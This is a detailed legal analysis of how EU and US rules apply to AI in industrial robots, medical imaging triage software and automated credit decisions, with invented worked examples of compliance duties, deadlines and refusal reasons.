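Suppose a company makes an industrial robot with a built-in camera system that uses machine learning to detect people and stop the arm before it hits them. The system is a safety component under the AI Act because its purpose is to prevent injury.

Whether it is also high-risk depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which lists the machines that need special assessment. Part A of that list includes built-in machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body must assess these systems, but not the rest of the robot. The Regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving". A system that keeps learning in the factory presumably qualifies. A maker that fixes the model before sale could argue that the system does not evolve, so it is not on the list and therefore not high-risk.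 This example assumes that the system qualifies.

| Date of sale | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Existing safety requirements; a notified body assesses the camera system | No high-risk duties |
| March 2028 | The same, unless the Commission's new AI requirements already apply | No high-risk duties |
| September 2028 | Existing requirements plus the new AI requirements; a notified body assesses the camera system | Determines whether the system is high-risk, but adds no duties of its own |

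The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its safety requirements are in its Annex III (the AI Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses). The maker's risk assessment for the robot must cover hazards that could arise as the system's behaviour evolves. The robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must record data on the safety system's decisions, and the maker must keep that data available for a year. The control system must withstand foreseeable attacks that could make the robot dangerous.

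By March 2028 the maker has to check whether the Commission has added to this annex. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add requirements through a *delegated act*, a binding rule it makes under a power given in a law. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents). They must apply by 2 August 2028, but the Commission may choose an earlier date, in which case a robot maker would have AI duties before a lift maker did.

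In September 2028 the maker will need the AI Act to determine whether the camera system is high-risk, and the Machinery Regulation to identify the resulting duties.

The robot maker may also need AI Act standards. Under a new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that meets harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act is presumed to conform with the machinery requirements for such systems. This presumption lasts until machinery has its own AI standards or specifications. The provision will probably not help the maker much in March 2027, because the requirements it is mainly meant for will not exist by then unless the Commission acts unusually fast. EN 18286, the only AI Act standard cited so far, is also of little help, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation does not yet cover quality management.

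The Omnibus does not make clear what happens to robot models already on sale. The AI Act exempts existing models only from duties under that Act, but the robot maker's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated act has a similar exemption, the maker may have to bring every robot it sells after the start date up to the new requirements, even if the model was already on sale.

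### If the delegated act is late

If the Commission adopts the delegated act after 2 April 2028, the act could miss the deadline, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and either can extend this to four. An act adopted after 2 June would miss the deadline unless both institutions announced early that they had no objection.

Lifts are in Section A, so the maker of a lift in which an AI system closes the doors and detects obstacles will be bound by the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028 without any further act. (The Commission can limit some of these duties where a product law protects people equally well, a power discussed below for medical devices.) If the new requirements for the robot started to apply six months late, its maker would have no such duties until February 2029. Article 2(2) exempts the robot from the AI Act's requirements, and the Omnibus has no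 fallback that would apply them if the Commission were late.

The robot would still have to meet the existing machinery requirements, and a notified body would have to assess the camera system. But the notified body could not require the maker to follow the AI Act's rules for training data, for example, because no law would yet apply them to the robot. The maker also could not use the AI Act's sandboxes until the Machinery Regulation contained the high-risk requirements.

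If the standards were late, the lift maker's duties would all still apply on time, but it would have no harmonised standard to help prove that it had met them. A late delegated act would leave the robot maker with less to prove and the people working near the robot with less protection.

### Aircraft and vehicles

The EU's civil aviation regulation is also in Section B, but the duty to bring AI requirements into aviation rules is much weaker. The AI Act already required the Commission to consider its high-risk requirements when making certain aviation rules, and the Omnibus extends this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts rules under these articles on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendments, describes this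 extension as a technical correction.

| | Lifts | Machinery | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the maker finds its AI duties | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, once amended | Aviation rules, if the Commission adopts them |
| What the Commission must do | Nothing further | Ensure that the new rules reflect the AI Act's requirements | Take the AI Act's requirements into account |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | None |

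Under the aviation wording, the Commission could consider a requirement, decide that it does not suit aircraft and leave it out. The duty to consider the requirements arises only when the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI, and the Omnibus does not require it to adopt any. The aviation list also omits the provisions on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which the Commission must carry over for machinery.

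There is a reasonable case for this approach, because aviation authorities already have to approve aircraft before they fly, and a general AI rule could fit badly with that process. The Omnibus states that the AI requirements should not interfere with aviation's existing system of assessment and enforcement. According to one recital, the Section B laws are expected to include matching requirements "in due course", but without a deadline, a maker of AI for aircraft cannot know when its duties will change.

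Motor vehicles are in Section B too. The European Commission treats an AI lane assistant as a possible safety component because it could steer the car into a collision. Vehicle law sets any resulting duties for its maker. The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles but covers machines mounted on them, so a lorry can fall under both laws. If it has an AI lane assistant and a crane with an AI safety system, the 2028 machinery deadline applies only to the crane.

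### Cybersecurity and the Cyber Resilience Act

Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The new Article 42(3) of the AI Act allows this for a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils the conditions in its Article 12(1).

The maker of an internet-connected lift controller therefore has to consult several texts. The AI Act refers the maker to Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires the product and the maker's processes to meet that law's essential requirements. The maker must then check its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the rule applies only so far as that declaration covers the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The maker must also show separately that the system is accurate and robust, as Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

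The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule. The European Union repeated it in the AI Act to make the connection easier to see.

The robot maker apparently cannot use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act in the same way. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, Article 42 does not apply to Section B products. Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation covers AI Act standards and common specifications but does not mention the Cyber Resilience Act. On the current text, a robot that meets the Cyber Resilience Act would not automatically meet the AI cybersecurity requirements that the Commission adds for machinery, though the Commission could change this in the delegated act.

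The Machinery Regulation lets a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme create a presumption that the machine meets the existing requirements on tampering and reliable control systems, as far as the certificate covers them. A company that makes both lifts and robots may therefore need different evidence for similar software.

### Double regulation and the safety gap

The main argument for changing how the AI Act treats machinery was that the Act and the Machinery Regulation would both regulate the same robot. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, manufacturers should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component under the AI Act and the whole machine under machinery law.

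The AI Act does not support the claim about two assessments. For Section A products, Article 43(3) requires the maker to follow the assessment procedure in the product law and includes the AI requirements in that assessment. Other articles let makers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management systems. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission concluded that these provisions avoid "any possible duplication". The Omnibus claims only that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps".

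The complaint about two sets of requirements is more convincing. Both laws cover risk assessment, records and cybersecurity, but they define "safety component" differently, so a maker would have had to reconcile them clause by clause. One annex with all the requirements would be easier to follow. The move does not fully achieve this, because the maker still needs the AI Act to classify its system and may need AI Act standards to prove that the system conforms.

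The European Trade Union Confederation has criticised the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present its case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, arguing that lawmakers gave in to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and left workers without equivalent AI safeguards until the delegated act applies. They note that the Commission has started work on the act, but want it finished well before August 2028.

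This description of the transition is misleading. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the robot maker would still have had no high-risk duties before 2 August 2028, the new date for all Annex I products. Moving machinery out of Section A causes a gap only if the delegated act is late or offers weaker protection than the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani also maintain that the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those of the AI Act. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record to explain why. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require such a record if the system has self-evolving behaviour. But only national authorities that make a reasoned request will be entitled to it, so the driver and the safety representative in the example would still have no right to see it. Their claim is stronger for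 training data, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation has no specific rules on it.

Standards cannot fill gaps in the legal requirements. A presumption of conformity helps a manufacturer show that it has met a requirement, so it has no use where the requirement is missing.

The fear that the replacement will be weaker is also reasonable. The delegated act must "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and provide a "consistent" level of protection, which is looser than copying them. It can add only health and safety requirements, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The new rules should cover a camera system that fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, because that is a safety problem, but they might not cover bias that treats some workers unfairly without endangering them.

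A more lasting gap may concern employers. Article 26 of the AI Act, on the duties of deployers, requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it and to inform workers and their representatives before using it at work. Article 2(2) removes these duties for the robot, and Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. The delegated act is unlikely to restore the duties, since it can only amend an annex about how makers design and build machines. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect people who use machinery, so whether an employer has to tell workers about the robot's AI may depend on the country.

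## One AI medical device under EU and US rules

When the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, medical devices stayed in Section A. A maker of medical AI will therefore find its high-risk duties in the AI Act itself, and must also follow the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI under the same statute as scalpels and pacemakers, and relies on regulations, guidance and standards for the details.

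Suppose a company makes software that analyses CT scans of the head. When the software detects signs of bleeding, it alerts a radiologist and moves the scan up the reading list. A radiologist still reads every scan. The company sells it in Germany and the US, and expects to retrain the model about once a year.

### Why the software is high-risk in the EU

The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

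A notified body may well insist on a class above IIa, because a long wait can kill a patient with bleeding in the brain, although the company might argue that its software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. The class affects how much evidence the company needs, but not the software's status under the AI Act, because classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body. The software is also a medical device in its own right, so nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component. It meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk.

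Some medical AI is not high-risk, including most class I software, which needs no notified body. A checklist that treats every health app as high-risk would therefore give some makers unnecessary duties. The main official guide to how the two laws fit together is by the MDCG, the group of national medical device authorities, and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives (MDCG, 2025). It dates from June 2025, so it does not cover the Omnibus changes.

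The company's high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. As with other Section A products, a single assessment will cover both laws. But notified bodies for devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, so the company should find out early whether its notified body plans to apply.

If the software goes on sale before August 2028, the AI Act's exemption for existing models will apply, but systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The wording doesn't make it obvious whether that includes software for a public hospital.

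### How Article 2(13) could reduce the duties

The Omnibus also added Article 2(13), which allows the European Commission to limit some of the AI Act's duties where a Section A law already protects people as well or better. According to a recital, the aim is to make compliance easier and avoid duplication while preserving the Act's level of protection.

The operative text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two conditions for limiting an AI Act duty. The product law must provide "an equivalent or higher level of protection" of health, safety or fundamental rights than that duty, and the limitation must leave the Act's overall level of protection intact. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the AI systems concerned, the duties it is limiting, and the conditions and extent of each limit.

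The Commission could probably accept most of the company's risk management work under the Medical Devices Regulation in place of the same steps under Article 9 of the AI Act, because the Regulation already requires the company to identify hazards, reduce them and keep reviewing them after release. Data governance is harder because Article 10 requires the company to examine its training data for bias and gaps, while the Medical Devices Regulation has no detailed rules on training data. A notified body might notice that the software works badly for some patients, but that only checks the software's performance, and Article 10 also regulates how the company handles the data used to train it.

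The first condition refers to health, safety "or" fundamental rights. The Commission could perhaps read the "or" as allowing it to drop a duty when device law matches that duty on safety alone. The second condition makes that reading risky, because dropping a duty's protection against discrimination would probably reduce the overall level of protection.

The power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It does not cover Article 26, so a hospital that uses the software must still assign competent people to oversee it. It also does not cover Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after sale and incident reporting, though the original Act already adapts both to products that have their own rules.

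Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. An act that the Commission adopts on the last permitted day could therefore enter into force as late as February 2028, six months before the duties start. If the Commission is late, the company, unlike the robot maker, will have to meet every duty in the AI Act. It is safer for the company to prepare for the full list and drop items only once a delegated act permits it.

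The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's procedures with those in Section A laws. Another amendment requires it to request standards that help companies comply with both sets of rules. Such a standard could remove much of the duplicate paperwork without limiting any duty, but the record of the first AI Act standards gives little reason to expect one by 2028.

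### The proposal to revise EU device law

A separate proposal could make Article 2(13) irrelevant to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the Medical Devices Regulation and the related law on laboratory tests. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Article 2(13) applies only to Section A laws, so if lawmakers moved medical devices to Section B, a delegated act limiting AI Act duties for those devices would have no effect.

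Lawmakers had considered this move during the Omnibus negotiations and rejected it. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had been exempted after pressure from Germany, while medical devices had not.

The revision is still a proposal. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's version, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reactions suggest that the committee kept some relief from the AI Act. In *MDR-Reform*, the German industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed improvements in how device law and the AI Act work together. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new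 risks for patients. Parliament, the Council and the Commission still have to negotiate the final text. In July, the member of Parliament leading the work expected those talks to begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026).

The industry argues that device law already covers the important risks. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life, so a separate assessment of the AI would, in the industry's view, add no meaningful check. The cost of duplication matters because about 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Commission's proposal, which the Council of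 the EU has published.

As with machinery, critics misread the AI Act when they object that it requires a separate assessment. The stronger complaint is that reconciling two sets of requirements is a burden. Article 2(13) is meant to ease that burden, but the company cannot know which duties the Commission will limit until the delegated acts appear.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the move when Parliament was considering it in March. The group, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, warned that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. This is slightly overstated, since a notified body would still assess the software under device law, but it fairly describes the duties that device law lacks. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, quotes an expert named Gilbert who finds it uncertain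 how, when or even whether all the AI Act's requirements would enter device law. Gilbert considers the Act's human oversight rules completely necessary.

The revision could also take some software out of the high-risk category by moving it into a device class that needs no notified body. The software would then no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1), whichever section of Annex I listed the device law.

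### FDA authorization and ISO 13485

US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. The company therefore needs FDA authorization before it can sell its product.

The FDA has a category for it, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software", in section 892.2080 of its regulations. The agency created the category in 2018, when it authorized ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that alerts specialists to possible strokes. Later products usually get clearance through a procedure called a 510(k), named after a section of the statute, by showing that they are *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market. The company would choose an existing product that detects bleeding and show that its own has the same purpose and is as safe and effective.

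The device must also meet the *special controls* in section 892.2080, which are binding requirements specific to this type of software. The company must describe the algorithm and its limitations and show that the product triages effectively, for example by shortening the time before a clinician reviews an urgent scan. The test data must include enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance for each. Software that helps diagnose a disease, or that marks a suspicious spot on the image, belongs to a different category with different controls.

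One way standards enter the US system is through the FDA's list of *recognized consensus standards*. A company can support its application by declaring that it follows a standard on the list, such as ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices. Using a recognized standard is voluntary, and the FDA can still ask for more information. Recognition applies to a particular edition and sometimes to only part of it.

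ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, has been mandatory in the US since 2 February 2026, when the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation incorporated the 2016 edition by reference and replaced most of the agency's own quality rules. A company that ignores a clause on design checks is now in breach of a federal regulation. The regulation refers only to the 2016 edition, so a newer edition would not apply unless the FDA amended the regulation.

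In the EU, by contrast, ISO 13485 is optional. The Commission has cited the European version under the Medical Devices Regulation, so complying with it creates a presumption of conformity. A notified body can rely on much of the work behind an ISO 13485 certificate, but the FDA neither requires a certificate nor accepts one in place of an inspection.

ISO 13485 points to ISO 14971 for guidance on risk management. The FDA did not incorporate ISO 14971, so the company can use another method if it meets the requirements of ISO 13485. The FDA also added its own provisions on complaint records and labelling, and linked the standard's reporting clause to its existing incident rules. Someone who read only ISO 13485 would know that the company must report certain complaints to regulators, but not which ones or how soon.

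### Updates after release

A company with FDA clearance normally needs a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model could easily qualify. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

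The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that they have three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

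Suppose the plan for the CT software allows retraining for new scanners under three conditions. The company tests the next version on 2,000 scans that it kept out of training, 400 of which show bleeding.

| Condition in the invented plan | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 92% of bleeds | 380 of 400 (95%) | Yes |
| Correctly passes over at least 90% of scans without a bleed | 1,472 of 1,600 (92%) | Yes |
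| Detects at least 88% of bleeds for every make of scanner | 51 of 60 (85%) for one make | No |

The company cannot release this version under the plan, even though it detects 95% of bleeds overall. The company could retrain the model and retest it as the plan prescribes, or submit a new application. Adding skull fracture detection would require a new application because it would change the software's intended use.

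The plan is one of the texts the rules depend on, and the company wrote it. The FDA's authorization makes the plan binding, so two companies with very similar products may have to meet different thresholds before updating them. A competitor cannot work out these duties from the regulation, and the public summary of an authorization may not give every threshold.

Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the original assessment generally does not count as a *substantial modification*, which would require a new assessment. But the Medical Devices Regulation has its own rules on changes, and under them the notified body may have to approve an update that the AI Act would allow without further assessment. The FDA's approval of a plan has no effect under either law. The company can reuse the test results in Germany, but it also needs to agree the planned changes with its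 notified body.

### One product, two files

The table below lists the main sources of each duty from August 2028, assuming the Commission has not limited any of them and lawmakers have not moved medical devices to Section B. "MDR" is the Medical Devices Regulation, and "CFR" is the US Code of Federal Regulations.

| Duty | EU source | US source | Where a file prepared for one side falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
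| Quality system | AI Act Article 17, with EN 18286; MDR Article 10, with EN ISO 13485 | 21 CFR part 820, which incorporates ISO 13485:2016 | A US file may lack AI procedures such as data management; an EU certificate does not replace an FDA inspection |
| Risk management | AI Act Article 9; MDR Annex I, with EN ISO 14971 | ISO 13485 through part 820; ISO 14971 if the company chooses it | A US file may omit risks to fundamental rights |
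| Data | AI Act Article 10 | 21 CFR 892.2080, for test data | A US file may say too little about training data; an EU file may lack the required evidence of effective triage |
| Human oversight | AI Act Article 14; Article 26 for the hospital | No general duty; 21 CFR 892.2080 covers only software that runs alongside normal care | A US file may not show how users can recognise and override errors |
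| Updates | AI Act Article 43(4); MDR Annex IX | 21 CFR 807.81; section 515C of the device statute for change plans | Neither side has to accept a plan that the other approved |
| Incident reporting | MDR Article 87; AI Act Article 73 for breaches of fundamental rights | 21 CFR part 803 | The triggers and deadlines differ |

In the US, a manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days to report a death that its device may have caused or contributed to. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation allows no more than ten days after the manufacturer learns of a death. If the company followed its US procedure in Germany, it could report a death 20 days late while believing it was on time.

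The clinical evidence can be a larger obstacle than anything in the table. In a 510(k), the company compares its software with an existing US product, but the Medical Devices Regulation requires a clinical evaluation of the software itself. To rely on data from a similar device, the company must show close technical and clinical equivalence and have sufficient access to the data, which a competitor is unlikely to provide. Even a thorough European clinical evaluation would lack the comparison with a US product that a 510(k) needs.

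### What studies of authorized devices found

Researchers have studied the evidence behind AI devices on the US market and how often manufacturers recall them. The first three studies in the table cover overlapping sets of devices, so their results are not independent.

| Study | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 950 devices with FDA authorization up to November 2024 | 182 recalls of 60 devices; about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization |
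| Lin and colleagues (2025), *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 | 113 recalls of 40 devices, mainly over software problems; 95.5% of public summaries gave no demographic information |
| Windecker and colleagues (2025), *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* | 903 devices on the FDA's list | Summaries reported clinical performance studies for 55.9% of devices; for 24.1% they stated that there were none |
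| Antonissen and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence in radiology* | 173 radiology products on the European market | 66% had peer-reviewed evidence, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020 |

In each of the two studies that focused on recalls, about 6% of the devices had been recalled (60 of 950 and 40 of 691). A US recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, so it does not always mean that hospitals had to stop using the product. Lee and colleagues found that recalls were associated with a lack of clinical validation. They also found that publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. This does not prove that their devices are worse, because larger companies may have more units in use and better systems for finding faults.

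The lack of clinical studies seems to be mainly a fault in the rules. A 510(k) does not generally require a clinical trial, and a company can often test image software on old scans. Incorporating ISO 13485 does not change this. The standard requires a clinical or performance evaluation in line with "applicable regulatory requirements", which here are the FDA's rules, so it does not require a trial if the FDA accepts a test on old scans.

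The recalls over software problems are better evidence that manufacturers applied the rules poorly. Quality rules already required them to test their designs and control changes, and a company that releases a serious software error may not have done this well. Nearly all the products in these studies went on sale under the FDA's previous quality regulation, so the results cannot show whether incorporating ISO 13485 has made things better or worse.

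The demographic information could be missing because companies didn't run the tests or because they didn't publish the results. For triage software, section 892.2080 requires test data from important groups of patients, so a company without such data would have broken the rule, and the FDA would have failed to enforce it. But the researchers worked mostly from public summaries, and the FDA sees much more than it publishes, so some companies may have done the tests and left out the results. Even then, a hospital choosing between two products would not know how well either works for its own patients.

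## Automated lending in the United States and the sample list of reasons

US lending law has no list of controls like the one the FDA has for one type of medical AI. A lender that uses a model to decide who gets a loan has to follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, writes most of Regulation B. These rules apply to credit decisions whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network makes them.

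### The duty to give reasons

A lender has 30 days after a consumer completes an application to tell them its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It has the same duty when it closes an individual customer's account or cuts that customer's credit limit.

A lender must give its specific, principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes a passage of Regulation B under which a lender can't simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment is hard to see, such as the age of the applicant's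 car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

If a lender uses both a model and a loan officer to decide on an application, its reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. For example, it cannot cite the model's factors if the applicant passed the model and the officer then refused the loan.

### The sample form and the 2023 circular

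The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces Regulation B's sample forms. Form C-1 has 23 printed reasons, including "Bankruptcy" and "Unable to verify income", each with a space to tick, and a final space marked "Other". None of the printed reasons concerns where people shop or what they do for a living, though a lender's model may use both.

Lenders can design their own forms. Proper use of Form C-1 satisfies the duty to state reasons, but under the appendix a lender does not meet that duty by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not the printed "insufficient credit references". It can add the reason to the form or write it under "Other".

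In September 2023 the CFPB applied this warning to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, which concluded that lenders using AI may not rely on the printed list if it misstates their real reasons. The circular also rejected reasons that are true but too vague. If a model rejects applicants because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop.

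The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars lists the circular by number in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). At the same time, the CFPB withdrew an earlier circular, which held that lenders could not use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but the CFPB decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the notice did not question the content of any of the documents.

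The withdrawal does not allow a lender to tick the nearest box, because the circular never imposed any duties of its own and Regulation B still contains the warning about the closest factor. The withdrawal matters more when a lender's stated reason is accurate but vague. "Purchasing history" accurately describes a factor, and without the circular a lender has a better argument that it is also specific enough. The bank references example suggests it is not, but that example involves a much smaller difference in wording.

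### A refusal based on spending

Suppose an online lender's model gives each applicant up to 100 points and refuses anyone with fewer than 60. One applicant gets 49, mainly because she often shops at pawn shops. (This kind of factor is older than today's AI. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of cutting credit limits partly because customers had shopped at pawn shops and nightclubs.)

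Under the commentary, the lender can select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

| Factor in the invented model | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income relative to the loan | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Repayment history | 21 | 20 | 22 |
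| Length of credit history | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Spending at pawn shops | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Total | 49 | 61 | 63 |

Spending is the main reason under both methods, with a shortfall of 11 or 10 points. The next reason is income under the first method and length of credit history under the second.

The lender's form has no box for spending, so an employee ticks "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again. Even if she now gets the maximum of 20 points for income, her total is 52, and the lender refuses her again. If she had known that spending at pawn shops counted against her and had raised her spending score to 13, she would have had 60 points and got the loan. If the purchases were her brother's, on a shared account, she had no reason to say so.

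The commentary forbids leaving out the principal reason, as the lender did, even if income also lowered the applicant's score by two points. A correct notice would have listed "spending at pawn shops", but it would not have needed to explain why the model lowers people's scores for this.

Many machine-learning models do not have a separate score for each factor, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Lenders therefore have to estimate how much each factor contributed. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two methods above. Those two methods suit points tables, and it is not obvious how to apply the similarity test to a more complex model.

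Lenders can make a similar mistake with a credit bureau's list. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. These factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision, so copying them into the notice does not satisfy Regulation B.

### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, made three changes to the regulation but left the rules on reasons and the sample forms unchanged. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and removed the "effects test", also known as *disparate impact*. Under that test, a neutral practice could be illegal even without intent to discriminate if it harmed one group much more than others and the lender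 had no adequate justification for it.

In the example, the pawn shop factor might lead the model to refuse far more Black applicants than white ones. Before the change, Regulation B allowed a challenge on that basis. Now the factor is a problem under Regulation B only if the lender designed or used it as a stand-in for race, intending to treat people differently. The answer may differ for a mortgage, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

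The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about effects, and that the old test rested only on legislative history. That history is fairly clear, since a 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The courts will now decide whether it is enough. Two fair housing groups and two firms sued in May. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and the written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending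 Protections*.

Accurate reasons probably matter more after this change. Someone who has to prove intentional discrimination needs to know which factors the lender used, and the refusal notice may be the only place to find out. Another 2026 rule made patterns in small business lending harder to see. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation's official web page, explains that lenders no longer have to tell the agency why they refused these loans. The businesses can still get the reasons.

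The April rule also does not cover every lender. When Congress moved most of Regulation B from the Federal Reserve to the CFPB, it left out many car dealers, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The CFPB cannot change the rules for these dealers, so "Regulation B" can mean two different texts.

### Model risk guidance for banks

Banks also have guidance on managing the models they use. For 15 years the main text was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

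The guidance describes good practice at each stage of a model's life. Before using a credit model, a bank would normally check that its design makes sense and that it works on data from outside the training set. Once the model is in use, the bank would compare predicted defaults with actual ones and watch for signs that the model is getting worse. The people who question the model should have enough independence and influence to get it changed. The same practices apply to models that a bank buys, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

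The guidance is not binding. Ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the supervisors consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. If a bank scores applicants with a conventional machine-learning model and has a language model write the refusal letters, the guidance applies to the scoring model but not the language model. Regulation B still applies to the letters, so the bank could breach it if the language model softened "spending at pawn shops" to "overall financial profile".

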